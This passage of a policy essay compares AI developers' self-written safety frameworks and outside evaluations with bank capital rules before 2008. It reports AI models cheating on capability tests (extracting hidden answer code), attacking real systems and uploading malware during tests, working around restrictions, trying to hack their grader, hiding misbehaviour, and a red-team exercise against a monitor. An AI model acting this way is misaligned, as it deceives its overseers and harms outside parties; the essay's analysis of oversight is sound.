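| What can a breach cost? | More capital, limits on business or loss of permission to use the model | A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, or a recall | $1m per violation in California, and in New York $1m for the first and $3m for later ones |

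The most important difference is who decides how much risk is acceptable. Banks put their own estimates into the Committee's formula, but the Committee had decided that capital should cover losses in all but the worst year in a thousand. AI developers make both the estimates and that decision. Because other banks used the same scale, RBS's supervisors could see that it had assessed its capital needs at an unusually low confidence level. AI companies have no common scale that would allow such a comparison.

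The American penalties are also small. New York's legislators cut theirs from $10m for a first violation and $30m for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For a company with $10bn of annual revenue, a $1m fine is less than an hour's sales. The maximum EU fine for the same company would be about $300m.

The EU code does limit the developer's freedom. A company must use methods at least as good as the best available, and include open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. It must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or no suitable evaluators can be found. The industry thought this requirement went beyond the Act, according to CSIS. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired one of the groups drafting the code, argued that companies shouldn't "grade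 their own homework".

Regulators also need staff who can tell when developers' safety work is wrong. The experts who led the work on the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments in frontier AI and working out what they meant for the office. Daníelsson and colleagues had a similar worry about bank supervisors in 2001.

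The public can check even less. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published report, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but outsiders can't judge whether the missing evidence supports them.

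There is a reasonable case for letting developers write their own frameworks, because they know their models best and the technology changes quickly. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the think tank AEI, argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start, because detailed rules can't keep up. Officials gave similar reasons for trusting banks' models, but the resulting capital requirements were far too low.

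As with value at risk, the industry's methods came before the rules. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the code with companies' published frameworks and, according to CSIS, found a great deal of alignment. CSIS also reports that American bills resembling industry practice have become law while stricter ones have failed. If companies had missed an important danger, a law modelled on their frameworks might omit it too.

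### Thresholds that move

Georgetown University's CSET points out that under the EU code a company must set its thresholds in advance, so it can't adjust them to fit a model it is about to release. This protection is useful but incomplete, because the company can still change a threshold by revising its framework at any time. It must record how and why it made the revision, and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of adopting it.

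Some changes depend on what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safeguards against severe harm. The new version allowed the company to relax a safeguard if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the danger to everyone, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm. Its conditions for relaxing a safeguard included announcing the change and remaining more protective than the other developer.

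In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them, but it could no longer rule that out. Its original 2023 policy had also promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, but in February 2026 Anthropic replaced that unilateral promise with weaker commitments. It argued that the world might become less safe if one careful developer stopped while others carried on.

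These arguments may be correct. If anyone can download a dangerous model, securing a slightly weaker one achieves little, and the EU code exempts a model from its security requirements when a more capable one is freely available. But the exemption covers only harm that the other model already makes possible. A company might also persuade itself that a competitor's model is more dangerous than it really is, particularly when its own model is ready to sell.

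A bank could not lower its 8% minimum capital requirement by pointing to a reckless rival, even if that rival might take its customers. Most AI thresholds have no comparable minimum set by anyone outside the developer.

Binding a company to its own promises also gives it a reason to make vague ones. Suppose one company promises in its framework not to release a model that scores above 50% on a particular test of biological knowledge, and another promises "safeguards appropriate to the risk". If both release a model that scores 55%, a regulator can easily prove that the first company broke its promise, so a cautious lawyer would advise that company to adopt the second's vaguer wording.

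There is little evidence so far of how strong this effect is. New York's requirement has not taken effect, and California's law is less than a year old. The small fines give companies only a weak reason to keep their promises vague, although they may also worry about lawsuits and bad publicity. The EU code discourages vague promises by requiring measurable tiers, and New York's regulator could use its rule-making power to do the same.

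Companies can also satisfy a general requirement without much thought. METR (2025) published a template for a safety framework, based largely on the EU code, with sample wording and blanks to fill in, but noted that it did not necessarily represent METR's idea of a good framework. A company that has thought hard about its risks could use the template to organise them, but one that hasn't could use it to produce a framework that looks much the same.

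Testing may be limited even at large companies. A 2025 review by the Future of Life Institute, quoted by CSIS, found that only three of seven firms reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as bioterrorism or cyberterrorism.

### What one good test measures

METR's time horizon is among the best-known measures of what AI models can do, and its method is unusually open to inspection. The time horizon measures general ability at technical work, which matters for safety because some feared dangers, such as AI that improves itself with little human help, would require that ability.

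Skilled people first attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. Then METR runs each model on every task six times and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%. A 12-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model works unaided for 12 hours, or that it can do everything a person can in that time.

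A hypothetical model with a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.8 would complete about 88% of one-hour tasks and about 15% of 100-hour tasks. If a company had decided that a 100-hour horizon was dangerous, this model would pass easily, yet someone who could try a 100-hour task ten times would succeed at least once about 80% of the time. That calculation overstates the chance of success because it assumes each attempt is independent. METR found that GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and failed every time on another third, so retrying helps only with the remaining tasks.

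Measurements at the frontier are also imprecise. In early 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The model had completed so many of the tasks that too few hard ones remained to show where it would start to fail. By May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

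If a framework had set its limit at 40 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 would pass on the central estimate of 12 hours but fail if the company required the whole confidence interval to lie below the limit. The EU code requires a safety margin, but the company decides what size is "appropriate".

METR has since added harder tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved. On METR's original plot, the length of task that the leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That is an eightfold increase in a year, and a bank's mortgages rarely change that much between annual reviews. Under the EU code, a company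 may go up to 12 months between reviews of its framework unless it has reason to doubt the framework sooner. It must assess each new model before release, but it could be using a threshold it chose when models were an eighth as capable by this measure.

Even the meaning of "an eighth as capable" is uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A company that set one threshold at 3 minutes and the next at 30 might have had much less warning between them than it expected.

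The times people take to complete the tasks are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a systematic error in these times could move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. So the method is good for showing that models are improving quickly, but less good for deciding whether a model is just above or below a threshold.

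The tasks also leave out much real work. METR chose most of them because a computer can score them, and models do worse on messier tasks that need judgment. In its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. A company that looked only at the time horizon might overestimate how well its model could do research on its own. It might also underestimate the danger of some kinds of misuse, because a person can supply the judgment that the model lacks.

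### What a company can conclude from a pass

A dangerous-capability test usually gives stronger evidence when the model does the dangerous thing than when it doesn't. A model that writes a working cyberattack has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time. METR normally spends at least one to two weeks on an evaluation, partly on choosing suitable tools for the model and checking that it had a large enough computing budget. It also looks for runs in which a model got credit by cheating, which would make the score too high.

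Testers who skipped the first part of this work would get a lower score without falsifying anything. German banks may have understated their risks in a similar way, by leaving loan officers' doubts out of their models. Developers have reason to want high scores for advertising but low scores on tests of danger. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

Safeguard tests can miss rare failures. If testers try 1,000 times to get a model to help with something dangerous and it refuses every time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about 3,000 of a million such attempts by users could succeed. Determined users also learn from each other, so their attempts may work better than the testers'.

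A pass therefore shows only that testers, with certain tools and a certain amount of effort, didn't get one version of a model to do certain things. This is useful to know, but it becomes misleading if a director hears that the model passed and concludes that the risk is low, as directors of large banks could from a capital ratio.

Governor Gavin Newsom had a related worry in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill. He objected that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also applies only to very large models.

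### Nothing to compare the estimates with

Banks could at least compare their risk estimates with what happened, because borrowers default every year and both the estimates and the losses are measured in money. Economists used such comparisons to discover that German banks had understated the risk of their safest-looking loans, and supervisors could check value-at-risk models against daily results.

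AI developers have no equivalent for catastrophic harm. No AI model has caused a catastrophe of the kind these laws are meant to prevent, so there is nothing to check an estimate against. If a company rates a biological attack as "unlikely" and no attack follows, it may have been right or lucky. Several American laws define catastrophic risk partly by scale, such as more than 50 deaths or $1bn of damage, but these thresholds don't help regulators work out how likely a disaster is.

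A bank could combine the risks of its mortgages and bonds into one total, however imperfectly, but AI companies have no agreed way to add a model's skill at hacking to its knowledge of viruses, or to convert either into expected deaths. The EU code calls for companies to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but they can do this entirely in words, for example by rating a risk as "unlikely" with "high" impact.

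The contrast is smaller for extreme events, since banks couldn't check their estimates of losses in a one-in-a-thousand year either. But they did have data on ordinary losses, which could show that part of a model was wrong before a crisis did. AI companies could use serious incidents and near misses in the same way, and under the EU code they are supposed to take both into account. But a hundred harmless mistakes by a coding assistant may reveal little about whether a model could help start an epidemic.

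The difficulty of expressing AI risk as a number could be an advantage. Under Basel II, every small reduction in a bank's estimated default rate cut its capital requirement. An AI company that rates a risk as "moderate" gets no reward for a small reduction that leaves the rating unchanged, so it has less to optimise. A director may also be more likely to question a vague rating than a figure with two decimal places.

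But a vague rating is easier to satisfy. A company near the boundary between "moderate" and "critical" may need to change only one word to release a model. Banks that manipulated their default estimates left evidence that Behn and colleagues could find years later, whereas a company that describes a danger a little too mildly may leave none. On balance, the vagueness seems to make AI rules weaker, because it prevents precise manipulation mainly by letting companies comply without it.

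Researchers could still look for bias by adapting the German method. Behn and colleagues compared banks that had a reason to underestimate a borrower's risk with banks that didn't. Researchers could give a developer and outside evaluators the same model and the same dangerous task, then see whether the developer's testers consistently got weaker performance from the model. They could also compare what a company tells customers its model can do with what it tells regulators. German banks charged more for risks that their official estimates left out, and an AI company's advertisements might describe abilities that its safety report missed.

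## 2024 to 2026: Whether outside testing and paperwork replace AI developers' own judgment

A developer that writes its own safety thresholds may still judge its models carefully. Banks' experience before 2008 suggests five ways this judgment could weaken. Compliance can take up the time of the people who understand the risks. A company and its evaluators can each rely on the other's checks. Managers can accept another body's approval, or a complete file, without examining the danger themselves. Risk staff may see the danger but lack the standing to stop anything.

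A mechanism counts as "present" if public evidence shows it operating in an AI company, "plausible" if the conditions for it exist but nobody has shown it happening, and "absent" if the evidence suggests it isn't happening. Nearly all the evidence concerns Anthropic and OpenAI, so the grades may not apply to other developers.

### Staff have moved towards safety work

Critics of Basel II complained that it occupied people who could have been studying risk. Compliance does not seem to have diverted AI developers' staff in this way so far. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that when Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026, it moved more than 100 technical employees off teams that make its models more capable and onto alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend) and other safety work.

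OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on an A100, an older AI chip, to search automatically for ways to defeat GPT-5.6's safeguards. This work addressed the danger directly, though it was not a vast effort for a company of OpenAI's size, since about 80 such chips could do it in a year.

The law requires little, which probably explains much of this. The demands on staff are also growing. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1bn over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Evaluators need answers from the staff who understand the models best, who also have other work to do.

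Their time may be well spent. In 2026 one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. METR reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, and a similar exercise at Anthropic also found some. A bank's risk staff would have learned much less from filling in a regulatory return.

### Evaluators rely on the companies they test

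In AI, outsiders trust the developers' own controls. It is plausible, but not established, that developers also treat the outsiders' acceptance as assurance, which would make the reliance mutual.

An accident in 2026 shows how responsibility can be unclear when two organisations run a test together. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. One model uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python code, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

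The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic eventually found four such incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. The tests were deliberately run without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on released models, so isolation from the internet was a crucial protection. Evidently neither organisation had made sure the tests were isolated. The British regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer over a similar gap between the bank and its supplier.

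METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in June 2026, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measurement depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
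|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

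METR's conclusion may well be right. But a director who read OpenAI's scores and then METR's conclusion might think the two organisations had reached the same view independently, when METR had partly relied on OpenAI's figures. A manager at UBS could have made the same mistake with the AAA rating and the low value at risk. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's directors made it. METR publicly warned readers not to interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability", because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. It added that their review had not changed its conclusions.

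METR also relied on OpenAI to report what the model did inside the company. OpenAI disclosed incidents in which the model misbehaved and tried to hide it. METR found this fairly reassuring, because a company that catches clumsy deception might also catch something worse. If future models misbehave much less, METR might worry more, because those models may have learned to evade the monitoring.

### Moving the evaluators inside

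Evaluators have responded by asking for more access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses dangers that arise earlier, while a company trains the model or uses it internally. Its main example is a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software that was grading them. Apollo says no test of the finished model could have caught this.

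In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the same incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) when he promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. He pointed to on-site bank supervisors as a precedent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The terms have improved since METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, though they still differ.

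| | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR at Anthropic (from October 2026) | Apollo at OpenAI (from November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The final model, a "railfree" version and written answers | Six staff with company laptops, office space and internal tools | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Company's control over the report | Legal and communications staff must approve it | No veto, but the company can require redactions in set categories | The company can request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

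Сизов (2026) reports the terms at Anthropic, based on the company's announcement, in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may also tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Mowshowitz (2026) describes the terms at OpenAI in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge.

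Before either arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. Gyges wrote that METR has too few staff and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to give up the audit.

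This criticism is fair about authority, because a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. But on-site supervisors with legal powers did not save American banks in 2008. Access is still useful because an evaluator who can read a company's monitoring records doesn't have to trust a summary of them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close this gap in knowledge. In its September announcement, Anthropic also wrote that the safety of its models remained its own responsibility. The Basel Committee gave banks similar warnings about relying on its rules.

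### What approval has counted for

AI developers could plausibly come to treat another body's approval as evidence of safety. OpenAI and Anthropic describe outside tests, but they present the decisive judgments as their own. In its system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report that accompanies a model, OpenAI classified the models' abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry as "High" under its own framework. GPT-5.6 Sol had not crossed the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks in its tests, but OpenAI wrote that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave this as one reason for stronger safeguards and a gradual release. RBS's directors would have been wiser to treat ABN AMRO's supervision and ratings the same way, as incomplete evidence of safety.

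Some decisions also probably did not rest on outside reviews, because the reviews came too late. Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models in August 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them had been low, but it thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR was willing to disagree in public, but its review appeared sixteen weeks after the date it assessed. At the pace METR has measured, the length of task that leading models can complete nearly doubles in that time.

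Approvals of earlier models may matter more than outside approvals. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reasoned that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, and showed no new worrying tendencies. This reasoning is sensible if the judgment about Fable 5 was correct, but it is weaker when the new model is more capable than the old one. In its report on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR called the model a low-risk incremental improvement on models METR had assessed before.

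Small increases in danger add up. If each new model is 10% more dangerous than the last, an assessor may dismiss every increase as minor, even though the fifth new model is about 60% more dangerous than the one originally examined. SVB's new supervisors made a similar mistake when they let the bank's old rating shape their view.

Governments have started to influence releases too. In June 2026 OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request. OpenAI objected to this becoming normal practice, but called it the best route to a wider release within weeks. The same month, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026), the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. Once officials can hold a model back, customers and directors may assume that any model officials let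 through is safe. British MPs worried about the same effect in banking in discussing "regulatory badging".

Recruitment gives companies another reason to collect visible signs of responsibility. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. This can spread good habits, though a job candidate can easily find out whether a company has outside evaluators but not whether it listens to them.

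### Hundreds of pages

Developers produce a lot of documentation, and some of it plausibly takes the place of judgment. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages. Amodei conceded in his September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and OpenAI has begun to prepare them for training its models. A good safety case forces its writers to state their assumptions. But a company that must produce one before it can proceed will probably find a way to write it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) considers a limit on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It suggests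 that companies could game this limit, though less easily than a promise to write a viable safety case, because perplexity is at least a concrete number.

The terms of outside evaluation also favour documented information. Apollo's staff can talk to OpenAI's researchers, but they can publish what they learn only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions informally that nobody really trusts a certain monitor, Apollo may have to leave the remark out. However, Apollo secured the right to disclose that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

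Anthropic's handling of the hacking incidents is evidence that paperwork did not replace judgment in this case. The company could have classed the incidents as a configuration error, since the models had been told they were in a simulation. Its researchers tested this explanation by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, even though the model acknowledged a greater chance of doing real harm. Anthropic maintained that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The records allowed the researchers to run this experiment, and its result made Anthropic's report less reassuring.

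Anthropic also built an automatic check that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which it published in October 2026, disclosed that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction. Anthropic then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The disclosures show that Anthropic's earlier controls were poor, but also that it kept looking for failures after finding the first ones.

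### Who can stop a release

Risk staff at AI developers could plausibly have weak standing, and there is some evidence that they did at OpenAI in 2024. Jan Leike, who co-led the company's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned that May. He wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Altman replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do. Leike's complaint is therefore better supported than Paul Moore's account of his dismissal, which HBOS disputed, though it concerned research more than the power to stop a particular release.

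In September 2024 OpenAI gave a board committee the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. On paper, this resembles the risk committee that Walker recommended for banks. SVB also had a risk committee, which knew that the bank was over its own limit on interest-rate risk. The value of such a committee at an AI company depends on whether people can warn it of a danger without going through the executives who want to release the model.

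Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, has proposed that AI developers adopt the banks' three lines of defence and set up internal audit teams that report to the board. His proposals don't show how any company works today. The Parliamentary Commission's objection to the three lines would also apply to AI developers, because an auditor with less status than the people who build the models may achieve little.

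In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Employees who thought their companies' own risk departments could solve this problem would have had less reason to sign.

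### A delay that no rule required

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. The company had decided that its next model needed better alignment and protection against theft than it could then provide. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he described the decision as a precaution and not a response to an incident. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) also reports the delay.

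This is the best single piece of evidence that meeting requirements has not replaced developers' own judgment. A company that took meeting its requirements as proof of safety would have started on time. Anthropic held back even though nothing required it to, whereas Northern Rock planned to pay out capital as soon as its requirement fell. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

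However, the delay may achieve little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Research continues during the delay, so the company will know more when it starts training. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect.

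Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. If it kept doing so as AI took over more of the research, Lifland expects the wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates all depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up its own development.

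The delay could have been sincere even if it had little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Six weeks of security work could matter a great deal if it stopped thieves from stealing the model. But the company's leadership made the decision and could reverse it, and the delay is little evidence of whether a safety researcher who disagreed with Amodei could have forced one.

### Too much reliance or too little constraint

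By 2007, banks had followed detailed capital rules for almost twenty years, long enough for directors to get used to thinking in terms of them. The AI rules are less detailed, and fewer officials enforce them. They are also newer, so AI companies have had much less time to confuse meeting the rules with being safe.

The leaders of AI companies also talk about risk differently from bank directors before the crisis, who did not generally warn the public that their products might cause a catastrophe. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet. Someone who believes this is unlikely to regard a passed test as proof of safety, but might still build the next model because they think it would be worse if somebody else built it first. Amodei rejects stopping AI development partly because he does not want authoritarian states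 to build powerful AI before democracies do.

Racing each other may therefore explain more of what AI companies do than compliance does, much as ambition explained more of RBS's failure than compliance did. A company in a race may see a danger clearly and accept it. Better tests wouldn't change that decision unless somebody had the power to act on the results.

Banks also differ from AI companies in having deposit insurance, which gave insured depositors little reason to investigate their bank and left more of the checking to supervisors. AI companies have no equivalent guarantee, but the people a disaster would hurt may not be customers, so they could not put pressure on a company by taking their business elsewhere. The threat of lawsuits gives a company some reason to consider them. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei argues that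 complying with AI law should not protect a company from liability. If it did, companies' lawyers would have good reason to advise doing only what the law requires.

Many critics think the problem is that AI companies face too little outside constraint, not that they rely too much on rules. Lifland supports giving the government power to block the training and release of dangerous models. He expects this power to involve contested judgment calls and "many huge problems", but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work in the public interest.

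This objection challenges the warning from banking because restoring a firm's own judgment helps only if the firm would use it to protect others. RBS's managers might have studied their capital more carefully and still decided to hold very little, because shareholders would gain in good years and taxpayers would cover the losses if the bank failed. An AI company that accurately estimates a 1% chance of disaster might also go ahead, since most of the harm would fall on other people.

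As of late 2026, the critics have the stronger case. Companies set most of the thresholds, evaluators work by invitation, and American penalties are small. But the government's interventions in June show that outside constraints can tighten quickly, and Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. If lawmakers agree, companies will have many more official approvals to rely on. The reforms that the critics want could then lead companies to substitute those approvals for their own judgment, which is a reason to watch for this while the rules are new.

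### Signs that substitution has started

Some of these signs would be visible from outside. Others would need an embedded evaluator, an inquiry or a whistleblower.

- A company announces a release date, or promises investors revenue from a model, before its evaluators have finished. Northern Rock told investors about the benefits of Basel II before the FSA had approved its models.
- After a model exceeds a threshold, the company changes the threshold or the test and leaves the model as it was. SVB did this when it lengthened the assumed life of its deposits.
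- Directors end a discussion of some danger by citing an evaluator's report on a different question, as RBS's board did with the supervision of ABN AMRO.
- An internal estimate of risk comes out much higher than the published one, and managers set it aside because the difference would be awkward to explain. The FSA had this worry about RBS's capital in 2007.
- The company closes every finding on time, but evaluators keep discovering the same weakness in other teams, as FINMA did at Credit Suisse.
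- Reported incidents fall almost to zero while models become more capable, and nobody checks whether the monitoring still works. Banks' trading models looked this reliable from 2002 to 2006.
- The head of safety stops attending the meetings where executives decide what to build, or has to raise concerns through the person responsible for the product. RBS's chief risk officer was similarly sidelined until 2007.
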